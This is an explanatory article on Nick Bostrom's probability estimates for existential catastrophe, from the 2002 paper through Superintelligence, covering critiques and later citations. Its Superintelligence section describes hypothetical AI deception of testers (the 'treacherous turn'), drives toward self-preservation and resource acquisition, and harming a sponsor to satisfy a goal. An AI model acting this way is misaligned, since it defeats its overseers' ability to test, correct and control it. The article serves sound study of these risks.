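# Nick Bostrom's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe

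## The 2002 paper and its figure of at least 25 percent

An existential risk is a danger that humanity will go extinct or suffer a failure from which it could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a paper he published from Oxford University in 2002, where he wrote that it would be misguided to set the probability of such a catastrophe below 25 percent. He has returned to such probabilities several times since, most recently in a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. The 2002 figure is the oldest and broadest of these estimates, because it covers every cause of disaster and has no date attached.

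### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would suffer. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is terminal but limited to one people, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

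The second half of that definition extends the category beyond extinction to include, for example, a peaceful world that stays at today's level of technology forever. It also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and a world war with conventional weapons, after which humanity could eventually rebuild. Bostrom measures potential against "posthumanity", a society of people with far greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives. He sorts existential catastrophes, which he calls "disasters", by how they fall short of it.

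| Category | What happens | An example | Bostrom's remark on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | An all-out nuclear war with no survivors | Eleven entries in rough order of probability |
| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches posthumanity | A world government halts technology for good | "Much smaller" than for a bang |
| Shriek | People reach posthumanity, but only a narrow and poor version of it | One mind copied into a computer outgrows all others and imposes its own preferences | "Substantial" |
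| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition favours minds that waste nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits | "Significant" |

A reader who doesn't think it would be catastrophic for humanity to stay roughly as it is will count fewer outcomes as existential catastrophes than Bostrom does. That reader should expect a lower total probability, even if they agree with him about every fact.

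### A probability without a frequency

Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the "best current subjective estimate" of the bad outcome. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024), a survey of how researchers put numbers on such dangers, distinguishes two accounts of probability. On the frequentist account, a probability is how often something has happened in repeated observations. On the subjective or Bayesian account, it is how strongly a person believes that something will happen, revised as evidence comes in. Nobody can observe a frequency of human extinction, so only the subjective account gives an overall figure any meaning.

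Bostrom illustrates the point with the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it did not know that. A subjective estimate can therefore be reasonable when someone makes it and out of date later. The 25 percent figure reflects the evidence as Bostrom saw it in 2002.

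In a footnote, Bostrom uses betting odds to illustrate such an estimate. If a ticket that pays one dollar when an event occurs sells for 25 cents, the price implies a probability of about 25 percent. He adds that betting odds cannot define the estimate, since "only a fool would bet on human extinction" because nobody would be around to collect. The problem also arises in practice. Beard and colleagues describe a question about human extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, which has to ask its users to trade "in good faith" because it will never be able to pay them. They also mention a proposal to trade in something that would help a person survive a catastrophe, such as a place in a shelter.

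### The direct method

Bostrom turns from listing catastrophes to estimating their probability in the eighth section of the paper. He asks how likely success is, meaning the creation of a posthuman world, and describes two complementary ways to find out. The direct way is to assign a probability to each way of failing, add them up and subtract the sum from one. These probabilities depend on questions of engineering and politics, such as how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating nanobots than to build one dangerous nanobot, how long governments could keep nanotechnology under strict control, and whether superintelligence will come first.

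Adding the probabilities gives the correct total only if no two of the catastrophes can occur together. In that case, ten risks of 3 percent each (illustrative figures, not Bostrom's) total 30 percent. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent, so the total risk is about 26 percent. If all ten have one common trigger, so that they occur together or not at all, the total is just 3 percent. The gap between the sum and the total risk for independent catastrophes widens as the risks grow. Ten risks of 10 percent add up to 100 percent, but the total risk is about 65 percent if they are independent.

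Because humanity can go extinct only once, the probabilities of the different risks can be added if each is the probability that this risk is the one that causes human extinction. If each is instead the probability that a risk would kill everyone, supposing that nothing else had already done so, the chances of surviving each risk have to be multiplied. Bostrom does not say which he means, but it hardly matters for his paper because he never combines the probabilities. He ranks the risks within the categories and publishes no separate numbers.

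The lists contain 23 entries, four of them catch-alls for "something unforeseen". An average probability of 1.1 percent per entry would add up to about 25 percent, and an average of 0.4 percent to about 9 percent. Both averages are consistent with Bostrom's descriptions of the entries and the order in which he puts them.

### The indirect arguments

The other method starts from general features of the world and requires no guesses about particular technologies. Bostrom discusses five considerations of this kind, which differ widely in how much they affect the estimate.

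He begins with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life in a universe with so many stars. The economist Robin Hanson turned this puzzle into an argument about the human future. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine stages between a suitable star system and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, and places present-day humanity at the eighth. Since no civilisation seems to have spread this way, at least one step must be extremely improbable. We may already have passed that step, but if it is still ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails, and ours probably will too. Evidence of life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

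Bostrom thinks the improbable step may well be in the past. Candidates include the first self-replicating molecules, complex cells and sexual reproduction. The long time they took to appear is only weak evidence that they were improbable. Oxygen breathing also took a very long time, but it could not appear until oxygen had built up in the atmosphere, so the delay does not show that the step was hard. Hanson makes a related point by imagining a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The hardest three would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar succeeds, each of those three takes roughly the same time, between 12 and 15 minutes. The time a hard step took is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it was. Bostrom concludes that the Great Filter gives at most "subtle hints" about humanity's chances, and it barely changes the estimate.

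The Doomsday argument would greatly raise the estimate if it worked. Bostrom (2002) gives an example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Suppose the ordinary evidence makes the smaller total only 5 percent likely. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so a person alive now is roughly the 60-billionth human. If people should reason as though they were random draws from all humans who will ever live, that birth rank is a thousand times more probable under the smaller total. With the 5 multiplied by a thousand and weighed against 95, the probability of the smaller total, and so of an early end, rises from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

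Bostrom does not use the doomsday argument in his estimate, though it is the one consideration that could have pushed the figure close to certainty. In the 2002 paper he allows that the argument may be sound in theory but holds that its conditions do not apply to the actual human case. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (Bostrom, 1999) gives one of those conditions, that there must not be many observers outside the group whose future is in question. If the universe holds a great many aliens, then finding oneself human at all is more likely when humans are numerous, and this cancels the shift towards an early end. The book chapter adds that one is supposedly a random draw from some group, but different choices of who belongs in it produce incompatible predictions. *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2003) also calls the argument inconclusive.

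Bostrom's more modest point about observers is that people should not take comfort, as they often do, from the species having lasted hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody lives on a sterilised planet. Even if natural disasters regularly sterilised planets like Earth, every observer would look back on a run of survival, as long as there were enough planets for some to escape. This removes a reason for confidence but does not show that the danger is higher. It applies mainly to natural hazards, which Bostrom does not think are the main problem, and he leaves open how far it applies even to them. If disasters were that frequent, he notes, people might expect to find themselves at a more primitive stage than they do.

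Then comes the simulation argument, which is Bostrom's own. He had circulated it in 2001, and the published version is Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* It concerns advanced civilisations that might run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people inside them. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that care to run such simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

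f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

With invented values of 1 percent for each fraction and a million for N, the product is 100, and about 99 percent of such people are simulated. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a million, so unless one of the two fractions is almost zero, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to believe either that almost no civilisations reach posthumanity or that almost none of those that do contain people with the means and the wish to run simulations. In the 2002 paper Bostrom calls this result "pessimistic" because it rules out many of the attractive futures. The result raises his estimate of existential risk, though he does not say by how much.

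Bostrom's last consideration is bias in human judgement. He suspects a "good-story bias". People judge what is plausible partly from films and novels, so they may underrate sudden extinction because it makes a poor plot, without heroes or survivors. Correcting for this would raise the estimate. Some of the research he reviews suggests that people are too optimistic. Around three quarters of motorists consider themselves safer than the typical driver, and 94 percent of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Other studies find that the public overestimates plane crashes, murders and a range of everyday health risks, and another finds the public fairly accurate. Bostrom calls the data ambiguous and warns that even firm findings about personal risks might not apply to risks to the whole species.

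### From "substantial" to 25 percent

Bostrom writes that it would seem unreasonable not to give a "substantial probability" to the hypothesis that an existential disaster "will do us in". His "subjective opinion" is that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he adds that the best estimate "may be considerably higher". Reporting that "Bostrom's estimate is 25 percent" is therefore inaccurate, because 25 percent is the lowest value he found acceptable and he did not publish a best guess.

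The arguments support the word "substantial", at least for a reader who accepts Bostrom's definition and takes the technological risks seriously, but they do not establish the figure of 25 percent. Bostrom says he has no room to explain how the indirect considerations combine with the direct ones, and no premise in the section shows why the minimum should be 25 percent rather than 10 or 40. Beard and colleagues class the figure as an individual judgement that Bostrom apparently reached by starting from the abstract arguments and then adjusting for "the balance of evidence". That may be how he did it, but Bostrom's paper gives neither a starting value nor the size of any adjustment.

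The 2002 paper does not fill the gap by dividing belief evenly among the outcomes of the simulation argument. Bostrom suggests that division at the end of the simulation paper, where he splits belief "roughly evenly" among three possibilities: that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, that almost none which does runs ancestor-simulations, and that we are almost certainly simulated. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, likewise reads him as ending up with about a one-third credence that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest. A one-third credence in the first possibility would put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 33 percent, above the 25 percent floor. But the even split is a new judgement, made "in the dark forest of our current ignorance". It does not follow from the principle of indifference used earlier in the simulation paper, which covers only a person's uncertainty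 about which observer they are. Bostrom explicitly denies that the principle requires equal belief in any set of hypotheses one knows little about.

Bostrom does not say what period his figure of at least 25 percent covers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it. A constant yearly risk of about 0.29 percent adds up to 25 percent over a century, but over a thousand years it takes only about 0.03 percent a year. Shortly afterwards, Bostrom mentions "a couple of centuries or less" when explaining which risks are greatest on that scale, but he does not apply that period to the 25 percent. Some of the slow catastrophes he calls "whimpers" would take far longer. The wording most naturally covers all of the future. If it does, readers cannot compare the figure directly with estimates for the present century, including the ones Bostrom later cited.

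Very little in the paper depends on the exact value. Bostrom writes that even a probability of around 1 percent would deserve "very serious attention" because so much is at stake, and he later grants that responsible thinkers could reach a "fairly broad range" of estimates. His practical rule, which he names Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, and a person can follow it just as readily whether they put the danger at 2 percent or 50 percent.

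### Where AI stood in 2002

Bostrom's 25 percent covers existential catastrophe from any cause. Later readers, who know him mainly for his warnings about artificial intelligence, can easily mistake it for an early P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth in his rough ranking of the bangs by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we are living, and genetically engineered disease is fifth. Bostrom presents the order as a starting point for discussion and makes no firm claims for it.

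Bostrom's rough ranking of bangs by probability puts badly programmed superintelligence fourth. If the items exclude one another, the fourth can account for at most a quarter of the list's total probability. Had his total for existential catastrophe been exactly 25 percent, and all of it bangs, extinction through badly programmed superintelligence could have accounted for at most about 6 percentage points. Because he gave 25 percent only as a minimum, the ranking limits this scenario's share of the total but not its absolute probability.

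In the mechanism he describes, which is familiar from later work on the subject, the designers give a machine the wrong goal, and its intellectual advantage lets it pursue that goal at everyone's expense. For example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals without necessarily killing everyone. Two neighbouring shrieks are similar. In one, a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until nobody can resist it. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Machine intelligence thus had a larger place in Bostrom's thinking than its fourth rank suggests, though he dismissed the version then popular in the media, a conventional war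 against robots of roughly human ability, as extremely improbable.

Despite his later warnings about superintelligence, Bostrom wanted it early in 2002. He reasoned that humanity must face its dangers at some point whatever the order of events, whereas a superintelligence that already existed could help with the other risks. It could advise governments, and it could speed up work on nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology that came first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by making it easier to copy human minds into computers, if that turned out to be the better route to superintelligence. He also noted that a long enough delay could itself count as a disaster for the people now alive, a point his 2026 paper takes much further.

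## How the overall figure was restated, cited and criticised

In January 2006, Bostrom repeated the 25 percent figure in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, a short article for *Global Agenda*, the annual publication of the World Economic Forum. He compared it with the views of three other writers. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie argued that the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years is more than 30 percent. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilization on Earth" no better than even odds of lasting to the end of this century. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, gave no number but concluded that the risk is greater than people commonly suppose.

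Bostrom writes of his own figure only that he had argued in 2001, when the first version of the paper appeared, that anything lower would be misguided. He still gives no date or best guess. He drops the words "subjective opinion" from the sentence, but adds immediately afterwards that any attempt to quantify existential risk involves "a large helping of subjective judgment". He also mentions publication bias, since people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it. That concern applies to his own list and to his statement that everybody who has seriously looked at the issue considers the risks considerable, because someone who found little to fear would have had less reason to publish.

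### A poll at a conference

In July 2008 Bostrom opened a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, which he thought might be the first to cover the whole range of them, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. In an informal questionnaire, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

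The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19 percent. It was 5 percent each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4 percent for all wars together, 2 percent for engineered pandemics and 0.05 percent for natural ones. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10 percent for a billion deaths to 1 percent for extinction, but for AI it was 5 percent for both. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

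Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with "a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros could have lowered the medians. They plotted the individual answers but did not state how many people took part. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were hardly a cross-section of experts. Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference may influence one another, which undermines the main reason for averaging their guesses. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that a report on global challenges nevertheless used the poll as the only source for its probability of unknown future risks.

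### "Fairly typical" estimates of 10 to 20 percent

In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom writes that estimates of 10 to 20 percent total existential risk this century are "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He adds that they depend heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable estimate "might be substantially higher or lower". He is describing other people's estimates, and he neither adopts the range as his own nor withdraws the 25 percent.

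Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 estimates are compatible, because the 2002 figure has no end date and the 2013 range covers one century. It would therefore be a mistake to report that his estimate fell from 25 percent to about 15. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent for this century, and at 17 percent for all later time if humanity survives the century, arrives at a total of about 25 percent. With a 20 percent risk this century, a later risk of only about 6 percent gives the same total.

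The evidence that 10 to 20 percent was typical is thin. Bostrom cites two numbers in a footnote, the 19 percent from the Oxford poll and 9.5 percent from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern's team had assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which accumulates to 9.5 percent over a century, in order to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. Rowe and Beard say that Stern picked the number to give the highest discount rate he thought defensible. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, left out Stern's number because it was never meant as an estimate. Both of Bostrom's examples concern only extinction, although his sentence is about existential risk in general.

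By 2013 Bostrom had also revised the definitions, replacing the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002 with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He measured success against "technological maturity", meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He described probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the available evidence, so a person can report their own belief accurately and still be wrong about the probability.

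### Comparing the figures

If the risk is the same every year, a total probability P over T years implies a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The table uses this formula. For estimates that run to the end of the century, T is the number of years from publication to 2100.

| Estimate | Event | Time horizon | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996: at least 30% | Human extinction | Five centuries | At least 0.07% |
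| Bostrom, 2002: at least 25% | Existential catastrophe | None given | Undefined; at least 0.29% if spread over one century, 0.06% over five |
| Rees, 2003: at least 50% | End of our present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 0.71% |
| Stern Review, 2006: 9.5%, a modelling assumption | Human extinction | One century | 0.1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: median of 19% | Human extinction, any cause | To 2100 | 0.23% |
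| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: median of 5% | Human extinction by superintelligent AI | To 2100 | 0.06% |
| Bostrom, 2013, on other people's estimates: 10–20% | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.12–0.26% |

Leslie's 30 percent is the most misleading figure to quote without its five-century horizon. It works out at about 7 percent a century, and the yearly risk is less than a third of the poll's, although 30 percent sounds worse than the poll's 19 percent. Aird quotes Leslie as calling the chance of surviving the five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent".

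The yearly rates are only for comparing estimates over different time horizons. A constant rate is a poor model of Bostrom's view, since he expected the danger to arrive with particular technologies and wrote in 2013 that most of the really big risks still seemed many years away.

The estimates also concern different events, even after conversion to the same time horizon. Extinction before technological maturity is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person must give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability over the same period. The collapse of civilisation could be more or less probable than existential catastrophe, since Bostrom thinks people might well rebuild afterwards. If Rees's 50 percent is right and one collapse in twenty is permanent, collapse adds only 2.5 percentage points to existential risk. Rees's higher number is therefore not evidence that he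 was more pessimistic than Bostrom about humanity's long-term future.

Specialists have also confused the collapse of civilisation with human extinction. Beard and colleagues describe Rees as having considered the overall probability of human extinction, although two of the three researchers had correctly quoted his sentence about civilisation in their 2018 working paper.

### How others quoted the 25 percent

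Aird restates the figure most carefully. His entry reads "Probably at or above 25%", keeps Bostrom's phrase about an existential disaster, and has a question mark in place of the number of years. Without that number, the spreadsheet's formula for the yearly risk correctly returns an error.

Effective Altruism Concepts' online explainer *The likelihood of extinction* keeps the lower bound, presents the number as a personal estimate and notes that Bostrom names no date. However, it changes the event to human extinction. The mistake is understandable, because Bostrom wrote of a disaster that "will do us in", and only readers who remember his definition will know that the phrase includes disasters people survive. Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk*, as of October 2021, quotes Bostrom's sentence, including the words "My subjective opinion", but introduces it as an estimate "over the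 long term". The editors added that time frame, which is a sensible reading of an undated figure. The same article converts Leslie's 30 percent to around 9 percent a century, which is too high.

The worst error is in a 2006 blog post. *Doom soon?* summarises the *Global Agenda* article and credits Bostrom with a chance of about 50 percent that humankind will be annihilated this century. Bostrom gives no such estimate in the article. Its only 50 percent figure is Rees's, which concerns civilisation rather than humankind. None of these four citations ties the 25 percent to AI.

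The poll's figure also changed as people repeated it. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer reports telling people that the risk is about 10 percent, or 5 to 19 percent, based on the Oxford poll, the Stern assumption and a 2018 Vox article. The Vox article gave the same range for "complete human extinction" by the end of the century. The writer could not work out where the 5 percent came from. The poll does contain a 5 percent median, but only for single causes such as AI.

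Rowe and Beard explain that lower bounds in particular tend to be misread because it is hard to calculate an expected cost from a statement like "at least 25 percent". Policymakers and journalists therefore often treat one end of a range as the prediction.

### Can anyone estimate this?

In 2013, the year of Bostrom's second paper, Tonn and Stiefel observed that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of human extinction high without a rigorous method for estimating it. Beard and colleagues later found that 45 percent of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated individual judgements such as Bostrom's low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. People who offer such estimates have seldom trained themselves to judge their own confidence and rarely say how unsure they are. Overconfidence becomes a particular problem once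 someone is publicly associated with a specific estimate.

The critics describe one improvement that amounts to carrying out Bostrom's 2002 direct method in full and publishing the probability given to each threat. Readers who disagree with one probability could then change it and see how the total changes. Beard and colleagues also recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

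More formal methods do not always produce more reliable numbers. Beard and colleagues describe two groups of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory influenza research and got answers that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) warns that better analyses would need large investments and says researchers should design them around the decisions they are meant to support.

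Rowe and Beard say that, in policymaking, an erroneous or overconfident probability may lead to a worse outcome than no assessment at all. In the more recent debate about AI, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is still no standard method for calculating P(doom), and people who give a figure do not all mean the same outcome.

Bostrom addressed this in 2013, writing that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty. The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar defence, comparing AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When someone has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use rough probabilities.

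This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unknown risk as zero. It doesn't help anyone choose between 2 percent and 25 percent. Avoiding a cave that might hold a lion is easy, but measures against existential risk can require large sacrifices, and Bostrom warns that people could exploit speculative fears to expand oppressive security bureaucracies or restrict civil liberties. How much of that to accept depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A rough lower bound is enough for what Rowe and Beard call coordination, which means getting people to agree that a subject deserves work, but a cost-benefit analysis needs a better estimate.

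Bostrom also turns the unreliability of estimates against people who find the risk tiny. He takes the point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the analysis is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a safety analysis estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion (the numbers here are illustrative). If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. The same formula can lower a high estimate. If someone thinks the reasoning behind a 25 percent estimate has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and would estimate 5 percent if it were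 not, their overall estimate should be 15 percent.

### Does the case survive a smaller number?

Bostrom's other reply, which also appears in the 2002 paper, is that the exact figure hardly matters. In the *Global Agenda* article he repeats that even 1 percent would be worth taking seriously. Accepting this requires no unusual moral theory, because about seven billion people were alive when he published the 2013 paper, and a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 70 million expected deaths.

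At a probability of one in a billion, the same calculation gives seven deaths, so the argument has to count people who do not yet exist, as Bostrom does. In an interview with Andersen (2012), he says that prioritising existential risk depends on a moral view in which future people matter as much as present ones. In the 2013 paper, he calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives are still to come. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. He concedes in a footnote that very small chances of enormous value raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

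The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the calculation in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts high estimates for the sake of argument, including the poll's 19 percent, and shows that they can make reducing the risk less valuable. His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a correspondingly shorter future to save. If an action instead cuts this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher.

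Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to calculations that focus on cumulative risk over the whole future, because people can usually affect only the risk in their own period. Such calculations also tend to leave out the background risk that something else will destroy humanity later. Bostrom valued a cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. In Thorstad's simple model, with Bostrom's billion people per century, a cut of that size in this century's risk is worth about 10,000 lives if the risk is 0.1 percent in every century, and about 50 lives if it is 20 percent.

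Bostrom can avoid this result if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If humanity faces two centuries at 20 percent risk and then only 0.01 percent per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the value drops to about three centuries.

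Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Bostrom had argued for something like it in 2013, on the grounds that once humanity has many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. He added that a technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to make and superintelligent advice about the remaining dangers. These reasons are plausible if humanity reaches that stage in good condition, but they offer little basis for estimating how many dangerous centuries come first.

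*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad that nobody should be very confident either way. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The objection has some force, because even a small credence in lasting safety largely determines the result. Someone who gives the two-century version a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the simple model, should still value that reduction at about 16 centuries. The importance of reducing existential risk therefore depends heavily on how likely humanity is to become safe, and how soon. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the risk after a good start at technological maturity "might be low", but gave no number.

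## What Bostrom said about AI risk from 2014 to 2025

In 2002, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways humanity could die out. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains how a machine far more intelligent than people could cause an existential catastrophe and what might prevent it. He describes the size of the danger in words such as "substantial" and "plausible" but gives no percentage.

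### How large is "substantial"?

Near the end of the book, Bostrom writes that the arrival of machine superintelligence would create a "substantial existential risk". He had used the word "substantial" in 2002, just before giving his minimum of 25 percent, but here he gives no figure. He also calls it "overly pessimistic" to be confident that humanity is doomed.

One endnote contains a figure of 20 percent for human extinction from an intelligence explosion, the rapid process in which a machine improves itself until it is superintelligent. Bostrom calls the number "arbitrary" and uses it only for illustration, so it is not his estimate of the risk. He asks how much extra danger people alive today might accept to get superintelligence a year sooner, if 1 percent of them die each year. His answer is an increase from 20 to about 21 percent. (The exact break-even point is 20.8 percent, because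 someone who waits has a 0.99 × 0.80, or 79.2 percent, chance of surviving both the year and the explosion.)

Elsewhere Bostrom gives a formula for the risk without assigning values to its terms. If people first learn to copy human brains into computers and only later build artificial intelligence, they face two dangerous transitions. If p1 is the risk of the first and p2 is the risk of the second, the total risk is p1 + (1 − p1) × p2. Bostrom compares this path with going straight to AI and finds it very unclear which is safer.

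He also explains why a yearly rate would be the wrong measure. An asteroid strike is a "state risk", which grows with the time humanity remains exposed to it. The creation of superintelligence may be a "step risk", which is confined to a single transition. Making the transition twice as fast does not halve a step risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. The natural measure is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, which needs no end date. That probability still depends on when they build it. Bostrom sees strong reasons to expect the danger to fall over several decades as people learn more about controlling such machines.

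### The argument about the default outcome

The eighth chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom begins with the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it from doing as it likes with the world. This is more likely if the machine advances from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days rather than decades, because rivals would have no time to catch up.

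What happens next depends on the machine's goals. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. Its only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom adds that such a goal is much easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare.

Bostrom argued that a machine could cause human extinction without any hostility, even if its goal had nothing to do with people. Under his "instrumental convergence thesis", most final goals give a machine similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine built to calculate digits of pi, for example, could calculate more of them with more computers. People are a possible threat to such a machine because they might interfere, and their bodies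 and surroundings consist of atoms it could use.

Bostrom argues that even a long record of good behaviour is poor evidence of what a machine will do once nobody can stop it. If a machine is tested in a closed environment and released only if it behaves well, one with harmful goals has reason to behave well while it is weak. He calls the later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". It can also happen without long-term planning. A machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

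Bostrom words the conclusion cautiously, saying that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have inhuman goals and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. He presents this as the outline of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome", and admits that it has loose ends. Betz (2017) reconstructs the argument step by step in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and keeps both qualifications, treating an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and catastrophe as a plausible default if one occurs.

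### Why a default is not a probability

"Default" here means what happens if nobody solves the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. The next chapter opens by asking how to avoid the default, and Bostrom spends much of the rest of the book on possible methods. Some limit what the machine can do, for example by isolating it, and others shape what it wants. Death is the default outcome of jumping out of an aeroplane, but that fact alone does not tell anyone what proportion of skydivers die. The overall probability also depends on how likely a solution is:

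P(catastrophe) = P(unsolved) × P(catastrophe if unsolved) + P(solved) × P(catastrophe if solved)

Every term is conditional on someone building superintelligence. In an example with invented numbers, catastrophe is 90 percent likely if the problem is unsolved when the first superintelligence arrives and 5 percent likely if it is solved. If there is a 20 percent chance that it is unsolved, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22 percent. If that chance is 80 percent, the total is 73 percent. The eighth chapter mainly concerns the 90 percent figure, so a person can accept all of it and still put the chance that the problem is unsolved at either 20 or 80 percent.

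For the formula to work, "solved" has to mean that the first project to get there has a working solution and uses it. Competition makes this less likely. Bostrom describes a race model in which every precaution slows a team down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each team does best to take none. Large differences in capability reduce the pressure to skip precautions, and additional teams increase it. The model's outputs are risk levels from 0 to 1, but they follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

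The final term in the formula is not zero either. A small group in control of an obedient superintelligence might permanently waste most of humanity's potential, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

At the end of the book he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb and calls the chances that they will all put it down "almost negligible". This remark concerns only whether someone will set off an intelligence explosion, so it is not a prediction of doom. Two paragraphs later he likens the challenge to an exam that will either fulfil humanity's dreams or destroy them.

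### Does the argument support a high probability?

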